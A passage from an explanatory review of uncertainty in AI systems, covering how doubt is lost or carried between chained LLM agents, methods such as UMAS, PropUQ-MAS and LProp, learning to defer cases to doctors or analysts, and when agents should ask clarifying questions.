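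Four OpenAI language models then attempted the maze task. Two copies of each model each saw half the squares of a small maze and exchanged messages about each move for four rounds. For three of the four models, exchanging stated probabilities worked no better than exchanging recommended moves. When the copies exchanged probabilities, a correction learned from 100 other mazes at least doubled each model's average success rate.

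Much of that gain may have little to do with conversation. The correct move was down or right 97% of the time, because every maze ran from the top left to the bottom right. Shi and colleagues tried a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with equal chances of down and right. For GPT-5.4-nano, this rule did about as well as the learned correction, and for GPT-5 the learned correction was only slightly better. Success also remained far below that of the small trained networks.

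Shi and colleagues also show why the shorter bound for actions is not necessarily an advantage. An agent that recommends a biopsy sends the same message whether the chance of cancer is 21% or 95%. In a constructed problem where two agents hold three clues between them, they reach the fully informed estimate in three messages if they exchange probabilities. If they exchange only actions, every message repeats the first agent's opening recommendation, so they agree immediately and learn nothing further, and that recommendation is wrong in a quarter of cases.

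Sharing evidence helps only if the other party can use it. In the maze task, longer messages did not solve the problem. When GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano passed on their full responses, their success rate was close to zero, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when it saw the whole map.

A clinic can apply the idea on a small scale, without collecting a billion cases. It could limit the conversation to two or three rounds and sort each side's estimates into three bands, which makes nine combinations of the model's estimate and the doctor's reply. After 1,000 biopsies, the combinations would average about 110 cases each, enough to reveal one that is badly misleading.

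## Carrying uncertainty through a chain of AI agents

A doctor talking to a model can ask how sure it is, but in a chain of AI agents most results pass from one program to the next without anyone asking. Suppose a clinic's software prepares a summary in five steps: it interprets the doctor's question, writes a search query for the patient's files, picks out relevant passages, fills in a field called "previous melanoma" and drafts advice. If each step is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

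Independent errors are close to the worst case here. The whole chain is right for 95% of patients if the same difficult patients cause every error, 77% if errors are independent, and 75% if no patient ever has more than one error. Later steps can also repair earlier errors. A checker that fixes half the errors after each step raises the 77% to 88%, but only to 80% if it also makes 2% of the right results wrong.

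All of these figures are averages over patients. Suppose the query step is right 99% of the time for four-fifths of patients and 79% of the time for the rest, perhaps because they have changed their names. The step is still right 95% of the time overall, but the whole chain is right for 81% of the first group and 64% of the second. Later steps could take more care with the second group, but the query usually doesn't indicate which patients are in it.

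### What a handoff leaves out

An agent choosing among three search queries might give them probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%, or of 36%, 34% and 30%. In both cases it sends the first query, so the search software receives the same text. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* to explain how doubt gets lost between programs. The entropy of the agent's choice is 0.33 bits in the first case and 1.58 bits in the second, but any score that a later program calculates from the query alone must be the same in both.

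Tool calls, summaries and filled-in fields hide doubt in the same way. In another of their examples, an agent has to find out where the composer of *The Dark Knight* soundtrack was born. The search results name two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. The agent passes on only that Zimmer wrote the soundtrack and was born in Germany, so the next agent has no reason to suspect that the question was ambiguous. The next agent could run its own check, and often should, but it would start from an answer that leaves out Howard.

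Some near-ties don't matter, though, because three different queries may all lead to the same letter in the patient's file. Oh and colleagues point out that high uncertainty at one step can mean either that the agent does not know what to do or that several actions would work equally well. Seeing a list of the alternatives often makes it possible to tell which is true, whereas a number alone is not enough.

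### One signal from the model to the auditor

*Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveys what happens to an uncertainty signal as it passes between components and people. At each boundary, the survey records what the signal is about, where it is available, whose doubt it expresses, who uses it and for what. Its running example is an assistant that answers employees' questions about company policy. An employee asks whether they can approve a laptop purchase for a contractor as an exception under the travel budget policy. The software retrieves passages that cover employees but contain little about contractors. It records this gap and uses it to decide whether to search again or let the model draft an answer. The table traces the model's confidence in that draft.

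| Where the signal is | Signal | What it is about | Who uses it | For what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the model | Internal confidence | The draft answer | The model | Controlling how it writes the draft |
| In the software | A score for the draft | The draft answer | The surrounding software | Continuing, declining to answer or calling a person |
| On the screen | A warning that the policy on contractors looks incomplete | Information missing from the decision | The employee | Judging whether to go ahead |
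| In the audit record | A note that questions about contractors often need a person | Whether the system is fit for such questions | An auditor | Deciding how the company may use it |

The subject changes between the second and third rows, from a draft that may be wrong to a policy that may be missing. To write the warning, the software needs the gap it recorded during the search. If it had kept only the draft's low score, it could have shown only "low confidence", and the employee would not have known whether to look for another policy or reword the question. Xia and colleagues conclude more generally that later oversight cannot restore a signal that the software has already dropped.

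A score can also suit one use but not another. For example, a score that ranks drafts well may be too poorly calibrated for an automatic cutoff. An auditor needs to know which cases the record covers. The scheme helps designers find where a signal changes meaning, but does not measure how much doubt is lost.

### Confidence laundering

Shi and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the maze experiments) tried to measure the loss. They use the term "confidence laundering" for cases where an uncertain decision is put into a tidy format and later components treat it as reliable because of that format. For example, a complete tool call looks ready to run, and "previous melanoma: yes" looks as if somebody has checked it.

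In their experiment, Qwen-1.5B, a small open model, answered questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several sources. Twenty times per question, the model wrote a web search query, read the results and gave an answer. The researchers labelled a question "high uncertainty" if the answers varied a lot in meaning. A second program then had to recover that label from what the model handed over.

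| What the second program received | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| The answer and a score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| The answer and a written description of the doubt | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| The answer and information from the model's hidden states | 0.874 | 89.3% |

Hidden states, the internal activations that probes read, carried information that the answer did not. The questions' official difficulty ratings could not replace them, since the share of questions that counted as highly uncertain was similar at every difficulty level (78% of easy questions, 82% of medium ones and 77% of hard ones).

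The table is weaker evidence against plain scores than it looks. The researchers calculated the labels from a single number, the semantic entropy of the 20 answers. If the second program had received that number, its AUROC would have been 1. The poor result in the second row therefore reflects the particular score they chose. Semantic entropy does take 20 runs to calculate, though, while hidden states come from a single run. About 79% of the rated questions were highly uncertain, so if the test questions had the same mix, a program that always answered "high" would match the accuracy of the written descriptions. The labels also measure how much the answers varied, not whether they were right.

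Shi and colleagues propose that agents attach "latent uncertainty" to their results, which is information about doubt taken from their hidden states. A designer could use a probe to turn this information into a score, compress it into a few vectors that the next model takes as input along with its instructions, or pass on some of the activations.

People cannot read vectors, so a doctor could not dispute such a message, and an auditor could not work out afterwards what the next agent had relied on. Closed models also do not reveal their activations, and a different model would not be able to interpret them. The paper concedes these points and recommends adding a readable summary when a person needs to inspect the handoff. In the experiment, written descriptions improved AUROC about two-thirds as much as hidden states did. Text therefore seems the better default for any chain that ends with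 a person, with hidden states added between copies of the same model.

### When averaging over steps works

A designer can estimate how far to trust the whole run instead of repairing each handoff. The simplest method is to average the uncertainty over all the agent's steps. Oh and colleagues tried this in February 2026 on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and reads and edits a database. GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 handled retail and telecom requests, and the researchers averaged token probabilities, entropy and verbal confidence over each run.

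None of the averages identified failed requests well. The AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.69, and all three signals were close to chance for Kimi-K2.5 on retail requests. In the telecom tasks, uncertainty fell more steeply toward the end of failed runs than of successful ones.

One reason averaging uncertainty across steps can mislead is that an agent can remove doubt as it works. Suppose two agents are equally unsure which of two patients with the same surname the doctor means. One asks for the date of birth, the other just picks a patient, and both then continue with equal confidence. Their average uncertainty is the same, but only the first has found out which patient the doctor means. Oh and colleagues therefore want estimates that account for the kind of action taken at each step.

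Replies from customers and databases also add doubt, which the agent cannot measure directly. When the researchers used the agent's own token probabilities to estimate how predictable the customer's messages were, the estimates were very different from those of the model writing the messages. Progress is also hard to measure, because only 4 of the 44 agent benchmarks the researchers surveyed mark every turn as right or wrong.

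Averaging did much better in a study of agents that debate. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *UMAS*, start from the log-probability of each agent's response in each round, called c, which is closer to zero when the agent is more confident. They keep a running value for each agent:

new value = (1 − w) × old value + w × c

The weight w grows with the confidence of the other agents whose responses this agent has just read. Suppose an agent's running value is −10 and c for its next response is −4. If the other agents are at −5, w is 0.62 and the new value is −6.3. If they are at −20, w is 0.27 and the new value is −8.4, so a rise in an agent's confidence counts for less when it follows responses from unsure agents. The uncertainty of the whole run is the average of the running values over all agents and rounds, with the sign reversed.

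Li and colleagues tested UMAS on five benchmarks, using an ordinary debate and DyLAN, a system that changes the team as it goes. The average AUROC was 0.75 with Llama 4 Scout and 0.74 with GPT-4o mini, compared with 0.63 and 0.65 for the best existing method applied to the final answer. Most of the gain came from averaging, since the figures were still 0.70 and 0.71 without the weights.

The two studies probably disagree because their tasks differ. In a debate, every response is another attempt at the same question with no new outside information, so averaging combines repeated measurements of the same uncertainty. In customer service, each step is a different decision, and one bad decision can ruin the run even if the others were easy. A clinic's chain of search, extraction and drafting looks more like customer service.

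UMAS can also compare several complete debates on the same question and pick the least uncertain one. With five debates per question, this raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on AQUA-RAT, a set of algebra problems, by 12.6 percentage points to 96.3%. But an older method that chose from five runs reached 93.7%, so most of the gain came from having five runs, which takes five times as much computation. The method doesn't help when all the agents confidently make the same mistake.

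### Inheriting and repairing errors

*PropUQ-MAS*, presented at the language-technology conference EMNLP in 2026, follows risk from one agent to the next. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, write u for the chance that an agent makes a new error, r_p for the risk that incoming message p is wrong, and α_p for the chance that the agent accepts the message if it is. The risk that the agent's output is wrong is

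r = 1 − (1 − u) × product over p of (1 − α_p × r_p)

The output is right only if the agent makes no error of its own and accepts none from others. In the five-step chain, if u is 5% and each agent accepts every error it receives, the final risk is 23%, which is 100% minus the 77% calculated earlier. If each agent accepts only half of the errors it receives, the final risk falls to 9%.

One test question asks how many hours each of four painters worked if they painted for 3/8 of a day, every day, for three weeks. The right answer is 189. Two agents needlessly divided this by four and got 47.25, with stated doubts of 20% and 30%. A third answered 189 with a doubt of 5%. A fourth agent then had to summarise. It reported an acceptance of 0.9 for each of the wrong messages and 0.3 for the right one, answered 47.25, and put its own doubt at only 10%. The formula gives

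r = 1 − 0.9 × 0.82 × 0.73 × 0.985 = 0.469

This is a much better warning than 10%. But the calculation assumes that messages go wrong independently, and these two agents made the same mistake. If their errors always occurred together, the figure would be about 35%, for the same reason that copied records should not count as separate evidence. The formula also doesn't account for the agents' disagreement.

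The agents report the acceptance figures themselves, and the figures are informative. When a sender was wrong, the receiver repeated the error in 5% of cases in the lowest band of reported acceptance and 97% in the highest. But with Qwen3-8B, treating every message as fully accepted lowered the AUROC by only about 0.01 on average, so most of the benefit came from counting inherited risk rather than from weighting it by acceptance.

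Liu and colleagues report a median improvement of 7.3% in AUROC for final answers, but this is a relative figure. In one of their tests, AUROC rose from 0.466 to 0.501, which counts as a 7.5% improvement even though the result is still no better than chance. The method was more useful on medical exam questions with Qwen3-8B, where it raised the AUROC of verbal confidence from 0.60 to 0.79 when the agents worked in sequence.

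Under this formula, an agent's risk can never fall below u, and a message that is almost certainly right can do almost no harm. Real agents sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, allow for this with a method called IE-Prop. For each message, a small neural network reads an encoding of what the sender and receiver wrote and estimates two effects on the receiver's log-odds of error: d_right if the sender was right and d_wrong if it was wrong. The method weights these by the sender's own estimated risk:

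log-odds of error = b + sum over p of [(1 − r_p) × d_right + r_p × d_wrong]

where b is the receiver's log-odds of error without any messages. Suppose that b corresponds to a 20% risk and that the receiver rejects a message that has only a 10% chance of being wrong. With an acceptance of 0.1, PropUQ-MAS would put the receiver's risk at 21%. IE-Prop might have learned from past runs that such a rejection adds 2 to the log-odds if the sender was right and subtracts 1 if it was wrong. The risk is then 58%.

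Ganguly and colleagues tested IE-Prop on small Qwen3 models in three arrangements of four agents. Its AUROC averaged about 0.05 higher than that of a version that used only the last agent's text and confidence. On maths and medical questions, IE-Prop did better than PropUQ-MAS in 42 of 54 cases. But with the largest of the three models and signals based on token probabilities, PropUQ-MAS did better in 8 of 12. PropUQ-MAS is simpler, needs no training, and may be enough when the agents' own confidence is already informative. IE-Prop needs past runs in which somebody has marked every agent's answer as right or wrong. It also scores an exchange using the receiver's output, so it can flag a bad result only after the receiver has produced it.

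### Passing on answers that can change

The methods so far produce a risk score without the alternative answers. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system from the group that described confidence laundering, keeps them. The first agent passes on a list of possible answers, each with a weight and some information from the agent's hidden states. When new evidence arrives, a trained network adjusts the weights and, in some versions, the hidden-state information. Suppose the weights are 60% for "yes" and 40% for "no", and the new evidence adds 1 to the log-weight of "no". That multiplies the weight of "no" by about 2.7, which brings it to 64% once the weights are rescaled to sum to 100%. The uncertainty is 1 minus the weight of the chosen answer, here 36%.

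In tests with two models on four benchmarks, LProp had a higher AUROC than four older methods in all eight combinations. On yes-or-no questions with Qwen3-8B, for example, it reached 0.80 and the next best method 0.70. It also gave better answers, though sometimes only slightly. It used 61% fewer tokens on average than AUQ, which has the model write down and reconsider its doubts, and 71% fewer than UProp, which samples repeated runs. Time and memory use do not fall in proportion, because the system still has to extract, store and update the hidden states.

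The LProp results are better evidence for passing on hidden states than the earlier experiment, because they measure how many errors the receiving agent corrected. With Qwen3-8B, the full system corrected more errors than versions that passed on only probabilities or a 128-token summary. However, the researchers trained its updates for each setting on questions with known answers, which may account for part of its lead over methods that rely on reflection or sampling. A clinic that switched to a different model would have to refit the system.

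The table compares the four methods. Their gains are over different baselines, so they do not show which method is best.

| Method | What it needs | Tested on | Reported gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMAS | Token probabilities for every response | General knowledge, maths, medicine and code; mainly GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout | 10.5 points of AUROC over the best final-answer method | Under a millisecond per question after the run |
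| PropUQ-MAS | Token probabilities or verbal confidence, plus reported acceptance | Maths, medicine and code; models of 4 to 14 billion parameters | Median 7.3% relative rise in AUROC for final answers | No extra runs; updates after every step |
| IE-Prop | The same kinds of confidence signal, the messages and marked past runs | Maths, medicine and web questions; models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters | About 0.05 in AUROC over the last agent's text and confidence | Training; scores an exchange only after it has happened |
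| LProp | Hidden states and training questions with known answers | Yes-or-no, maths and multi-source questions; models of 7 and 8 billion parameters | Highest AUROC in all eight settings | Fewest tokens of the methods compared; training for each model |

PropUQ-MAS would be the easiest of these to add to a clinic's existing agents, since it can run on verbal confidence and needs no training. But the experiments used exam-style questions and mostly small models, and no doctor or other user acted on the scores. A clinic would also have to check a risk of 47% against its own outcomes before treating it as a probability.

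### A handoff record

For most chains, a practical first step is to pass on a short record with each result that matters. In the clinic, an agent searches the patient's files for an earlier melanoma and passes its finding to an agent that drafts a summary for the doctor. The usual handoff would be "previous melanoma: yes". A fuller one might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | Previous melanoma: yes. Of the last 50 results of this kind that the clinic checked, 41 were right. |
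| Alternatives | The letter is about another patient with the same surname; the earlier growth was benign. |
| Evidence | One letter from 2022. Two later summaries copy it. A 2019 questionnaire says "no previous cancers" but may be older than the melanoma. |
| Reason for doubt | The letter gives no date of birth. The search found no pathology report and did not cover other hospitals. |
| What would change the answer | A pathology report from the hospital that sent the letter, or the patient's own account of the operation. |

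This layout is an untested suggestion. Its fields are meant to preserve information that handoffs lose. The alternatives let the next agent see whether a near-tie matters, and the list of evidence keeps it from counting the letter three times. The reason for doubt helps it decide whether to ask the user or search again, which a single score cannot do.

Software should fill in as much of the record as it can from its own logs, such as which files it searched and which documents are copies. A language model asked to explain its doubt afterwards may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its choice. The record also has to stay short, because each later agent must process everything it receives. The drafting agent could pass on the records relevant to the doctor's decision and link to the rest.

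Whether this record affects the decision depends on what the doctor has found. A confirmed melanoma would raise the image model's estimate from 30% to 56%, and confirmation that there was none would lower it to 28%, so a clinic with a 20% cutoff would order a biopsy either way. If the doctor has examined the lesion and judged it benign, the same two results give 22% and 8%, assuming that judgement is independent of the other evidence. These fall on either side of the cutoff, so it is worth phoning the other hospital before the patient goes home.

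## Deciding who answers and when to ask

A clinic that receives more photographs than its doctor can examine has to choose which ones the doctor examines and which a model handles alone. Deferral means passing a case from the model to a person, or the reverse, instead of answering it. Learning to defer is the branch of machine learning that trains software to make this choice. The software can also ask the doctor one question and then continue with the case itself, which takes less of the doctor's time. In both cases, the software has to estimate whether the person's help is worth the time it takes.

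### The deferral rule

Let x be what the software can observe about a case and f_y(x) the model's probability for answer y. If the model answers, it gives its most probable answer and is wrong with probability 1 − max f_y(x), assuming its probabilities are accurate. If the person answers, the chance of a mistake is 1 − Pr(person right | x). The router, the program that chooses between them, makes the fewest mistakes by deferring whenever

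Pr(person right | x) > max over y of f_y(x)

Consulting a person also takes up their time. If each consultation carries a penalty c, measured as a fraction of the penalty for a wrong answer, the router should defer only when the person's advantage exceeds c. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) uses a penalty of 0.05 in one experiment, so twenty consultations count as much as one mistake. The table applies the rule to four invented lesions.

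| Lesion | Model's top probability | Doctor's chance of being right | Doctor's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 97% | 2 points |
| B | 70% | 85% | 15 points |
| C | 55% | 58% | 3 points |
| D | 60% | 80% | 20 points |

If deferring carried no penalty, the doctor would see all four cases. With a penalty of 0.05 per case, only B and D are worth deferring. If the doctor has time for just one, it should be D. Rejection learning, an older approach that defers the cases where the model's confidence is lowest, would defer C and gain almost nothing, because the doctor also finds that lesion difficult.

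A limit on the doctor's time works like a higher charge for asking. Any charge between 0.15 and 0.20 would send only case D to the doctor. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) score each case and defer according to a threshold. A clinic could therefore lower its deferral rate on a busy day by changing the threshold, without retraining anything.

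With several doctors, the router has to assign all the cases together. Suppose two doctors each have time for one case. The first is right 90% of the time on lesion B and 88% on lesion D, and the second is right 85% of the time on B and 60% on D. Giving B to the first doctor and D to the second yields an expected 1.50 correct answers, while swapping them yields 1.73. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) tested a system of this kind on fraud detection, with simulated teams of nine analysts who each had a workload limit. The system reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average.

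Who should answer can also depend on how serious each kind of error is. Suppose the model gives a lesion a 15% chance of being malignant, below the clinic's 20% cutoff for a biopsy. The doctor catches 80% of malignant lesions like this one and raises a false alarm on 10% of benign ones. The model would be right 85% of the time and the doctor 88.5%. If both kinds of error count as a loss of 1, that advantage is too small to justify a charge of 0.05 for the doctor's time. But if a missed cancer counts as a loss of 4 and an unnecessary biopsy as 1, the expected loss is 0.60 with the model and 0.21 with the doctor. Deferring to the doctor is then worthwhile even if the charge is 0.20, a twentieth of the loss from a missed cancer.

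The router must learn the person's chance of being right from past cases. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), by Mozannar and Sontag, does this by adding "defer" to the list of possible answers. A neural network divides a total share of 1 among the labels and "defer", and training minimises

loss = −log(share of the true label) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × log(share of "defer")

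Suppose that, among lesions like this one, 60% are melanomas, 40% are moles and the doctor is right 80% of the time. The loss is lowest when the shares are proportional to those three numbers, which gives 33% to melanoma, 22% to mole and 44% to "defer". "Defer" has the largest share exactly when the doctor's chance of being right exceeds the probability of the most likely diagnosis, so choosing the option with the largest share follows the rule.

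### What the router cannot see

Suppose a group of patients all look the same to the software, and the model is right for 70% of them. The doctor has known 40% of them for years and is right for 95% of those but only 45% of the rest, which averages 65%. Because 65% is lower than 70%, the router never defers to the doctor, and accuracy is 70%. If it had data on which patients the doctor knows, it could send the doctor only those, and accuracy would be 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%.

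More training data would not recover the missing ten points, because nothing in x separates the familiar patients from the others. Nalisnick and colleagues state the general condition in a theorem. Suppose the router's estimates of the person's accuracy are calibrated for the groups into which it sorts cases. Then it makes the fewest possible mistakes if and only if no group mixes cases where the person is better with cases where the model is better. When the person has information that is not in x, the router can only use the person's average accuracy for each x. This causes no extra mistakes if the hidden information never changes who is better. A doctor who was right about 75% of the unfamiliar patients would beat the model on both kinds, and the router would correctly defer every patient to the doctor. In the example, the doctor's 95% and 45% fall on either side of the model's 70%, so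 some loss is unavoidable.

Hidden information also makes a person worth consulting. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that nobody can beat the best possible predictor based on the input x without knowing something outside x. Real models fall short of that ideal, so a doctor may still do better on some photographs without any extra facts. But the more finely the doctor distinguishes between patients, the more finely the router must too, until it contains so much of the doctor's knowledge that it could almost replace the doctor.

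A clinic can sometimes find out which patients the doctor knows before routing them. Adding the number of earlier visits to the router's input would identify most of these patients. The doctor could also look through the day's list and claim the patients they know, which reverses the direction of deferral. Combining the two judgements, as in the earlier clinic calculation, avoids the routing problem but requires the doctor to assess every patient.

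A router's output can also show uncertainty about who is better. In *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, Fang and Nalisnick (2026) have the router return a prediction set instead of a plain yes or no, and they report safer decisions on tasks that included image and hate-speech classification. If the set contains both "defer" and "do not defer", the clinic could have the doctor take a quick look.

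### People who tire and people who adapt

The rule treats the doctor's accuracy as fixed, but it can change within a morning. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues therefore make the person's chance of being right depend on time as well as on x. Their router is a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one case to the next. It also receives the outcome of the last case it deferred.

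Mou and colleagues trained the system to classify photographs alongside simulated people, whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real labellers. The human-machine team was 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points more accurate than with ordinary learning to defer. When the researchers replayed the labellers' actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last was too small to distinguish from chance with 200 answers per person.

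Most of this gain came from learning the usual pattern over time. Withholding all feedback about the person's recent answers reduced it by at most 0.36 points. A clinic might therefore get much of the benefit from knowing when its doctors tend to tire. Feedback mattered more when the person departed from the usual pattern, but the router receives feedback only on cases it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired doctor, it gets no feedback showing whether the doctor has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case to check. They also warn that an employer could use records of this feedback to monitor staff.

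Which cases the software defers can affect the person's accuracy. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found that three standard deferral methods send people a disproportionate share of the rarer class. In a set of chest X-rays, about one in 31 training images showed a collapsed lung. When the software deferred 10% of all test cases, it deferred between 38% and 48% of the collapsed lungs. If the test images had the same mix as the training images, roughly one in seven of the X-rays a radiologist received would show a collapsed lung.

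To see how a skewed selection affects people, Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 online participants to classify 150 photographs of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Participants correctly classified 79% of the smooth galaxies when 10% of the photographs showed smooth galaxies, 72% when half did, and 62% when 90% did. Accuracy on the galaxies that were not smooth also fell when they were the majority.

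Studies of airport screening usually find the opposite, that people miss rare targets. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that their participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers. In the skewed conditions, participants who switched after a longer run were more often wrong, though that analysis was exploratory. Participants also never learned whether they were right, whereas a doctor eventually sees biopsy results. Still, a confusion matrix measured on a doctor's ordinary patients may not hold for the patients a router selects. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the mix may be uneven, but they have not tested this.

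### Fraud detection when conditions change

If the clinic replaces its camera, the router's estimates of the model's and the doctor's accuracy may become unreliable. In *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) argue that software should then switch to a different deferral policy. They report that two methods based on this idea beat leading alternatives on fraud detection. Pearson's 2024 thesis of the same title describes both methods.

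One method uses a form of conformal prediction that lists an answer only if the new case resembles past cases with that answer. An application that resembles neither past frauds nor past legitimate applications gets an empty list. The software sends it to the available analyst with the best average record and uses ordinary learning to defer for all other applications. The other method uses a single policy for all cases but relies less on its estimates when a case is unfamiliar. It moves the model's probabilities closer together and the estimate of each analyst's accuracy toward that analyst's average.

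Pearson tested them on a synthetic dataset of bank account applications. An alert system had flagged about 29,000 of these as suspicious, and 12% of those were fraudulent. To imitate a change in conditions, Pearson added random noise to a fifth of the test cases. Five simulated analysts handled 40% of the test cases. The table gives the weighted errors per 100 applications, where a missed fraud counts as 1 and rejecting an honest customer counts as about 0.06.

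| Noise | Switching policies | Trusting estimates less | Ordinary learning to defer | Unfamiliar cases to analysts, rest to model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical entries only | 5.06 | 4.93 | 5.07 | 5.36 |
| Low, all entries | 5.18 | 5.17 | 5.55 | 5.39 |
| High, all entries | 4.83 | 5.48 | 5.89 | 5.75 |

Switching between policies cost 18% less than ordinary learning to defer under high noise, but made no real difference when only the numerical entries changed. Across a larger set of tests, ordinary learning to defer usually beat the simple policy in the last column when noise was mild and analysts could take 40% or 50% of the cases. Under medium or high noise, the simple policy did better 78% of the time. Neither policy was best throughout, which supports switching between them.

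Sending unfamiliar cases to people helps only if they handle them better than the model does. Pearson's analysts were formulas with preset error rates, and random noise is easier to recognise than a new kind of fraud. In the clinic, the doctor may handle photographs from a new camera well because the patient is in the room, but a rare disease could be unfamiliar to both the doctor and the model.

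### What a question is worth

The doubt may also concern what the doctor wants. Suppose the doctor tells an agent to book a follow-up for "Mrs Novak", and the clinic has two patients with that name. Booking the right patient is worth 10, booking the wrong one costs 20, and asking costs 1 because it interrupts the doctor. If p is the chance that the agent's best guess is right, then

value of acting = 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

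value of asking = 10 − 1 = 9

The agent should ask when 30p − 20 is less than 9, or when p is below 29/30 (about 97%). If both patients are equally likely, acting is worth −5 on average, which is 14 less than asking. In general, the agent should ask when the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by the difference in value between a right action and a wrong one, exceeds the penalty for asking.

The calculation assumes that the reply is always correct. If one reply in ten is wrong, asking is worth only 6 and the cutoff falls to 87%. The agent's confidence must also be calibrated. An agent that is 98% sure but right only 80% of the time will act without asking and earn an average of 4, less than half of what it would earn by asking if replies were always correct.

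A question is also wasted if every interpretation leads to the same action, for example when several search queries would find the same letter. The agent therefore has to estimate how much worse the result would be if it acted on the wrong interpretation.

Robots can use prediction sets for a similar decision. The robot lists the actions the person might want, using a cutoff based on past requests. If the list has only one action, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks. The designer must choose a coverage rate that suits the stakes, since 90% might be enough for fetching a cup but not for handling medicine.

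### Assistance games

Assistance games extend this calculation to a series of decisions. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016 under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". A person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on preferences that only the person knows. The machine starts with a probability for each possible set of preferences and updates these probabilities as it observes the person's actions. Booking for Mrs Novak is a very short assistance game in which the unknown preference is which patient the doctor means, and the machine can ask.

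In the longer game, questions are only one source of evidence. If the doctor opened one Mrs Novak's file a minute before giving the instruction, the agent can raise the probability that the doctor means her, perhaps enough that it need not ask. The doctor can also choose actions that are easy to interpret, such as giving a date of birth the first time. A question that seems not worth asking for one booking may be worth asking if the answer also applies to the next fifty.

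The model also shows why letting a person stop the machine can be useful. Suppose the agent is 80% sure of its guess, so that acting at once is worth 4. If it first shows the doctor the planned booking, and the doctor cancels every wrong one, the result is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, minus whatever the doctor's attention is worth. The benefit comes entirely from the agent's doubt, so an agent that is certain of its guess assigns no value to waiting for approval, even if the guess is wrong.

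These conclusions depend on the person's behaviour being good evidence of what they want. The doctor may have opened the file by mistake, may approve a booking without reading it, or may not yet know what they want. The machine can learn a preference only if that preference was among those it considered possible at the start. Exact solutions also become hard to compute as the number of possible preferences and steps grows, so a practical agent has to approximate them.

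### Whether language models ask

When an agent states its confidence as a single number, that number may not show why it is unsure. An agent told to buy "a shirt" may be unsure because the shop sells hundreds, or because the customer didn't specify a colour, and it needs to ask the customer only in the second case. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, a June 2026 study by Gregory Matsnev, tested a prompt that separates these two kinds of doubt. At each step, the agent first rates how incomplete the request is, from 0 if it is complete, to 0.5 if at least one detail is open, to 1 if critical details are missing. It must ask if the rating is 0.5 or more. It then separately rates its confidence in its next action.

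Matsnev ran five language models on two sets of tasks, online shopping and simulated housework, after deleting details from half the instructions, such as the colour of a product or the place to put a mug. If the agent asked about an incomplete task, it received the full instruction. Matsnev scored the agents by F1, which combines the share of questions that were necessary with the share of incomplete tasks on which the agent asked. The new prompt raised the average F1 by about 0.28 over a prompt that asked for one confidence figure, and by about 0.21 over a version that also kept past figures in memory.

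The improvement is smaller than it looks, because the older prompts did very poorly. An agent that asked about every task would have an F1 of 0.67, since half its questions would be necessary and it would miss no incomplete task. The new prompt averaged 0.68 on housework and 0.46 on shopping. With that prompt, the agent's decisions about whether to ask were right 68% of the time on housework and 49% on shopping, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

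The averages also hide large differences between models and tasks. On housework, 94% of GPT-5.1's questions were necessary, but it asked about only 48% of the incomplete tasks. On shopping, it asked questions on 10% of the incomplete tasks, and most of its questions were unnecessary. GLM-4.7 did much better on shopping, with an F1 of 0.76. A designer would therefore have to test the prompt with the particular model and task.

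Lowering the cutoff to 0.25 raised the average F1 only slightly, while raising the cutoff to 0.75 reduced F1 a lot. These cutoffs are not directly comparable with the 97% in the booking example, because the rating measures how complete the request is, not the chance that the agent's guess is wrong. The models' ordinary confidence was not a reliable estimate of that chance either. GPT-5.1's stated confidence exceeded its success rate with every prompt and benchmark, with calibration errors from 0.24 to 0.66.

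Across the study's five benchmarks, average task success fell from 28.6% with the simplest prompt to 27.0% with the new one. Matsnev attributes this to agents reasoning about whether the request was complete instead of doing the task. With about 2,500 runs per prompt, a drop of this size could also be due to chance.

### Which object does the person mean?

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studies doubt about which object a description refers to. In its puzzle task, a person sees a target pattern and tells an AI system which pieces to place. The AI sees the 24 available pieces but not the pattern, so "the pink spiral" may be clear to the person but match two pieces.

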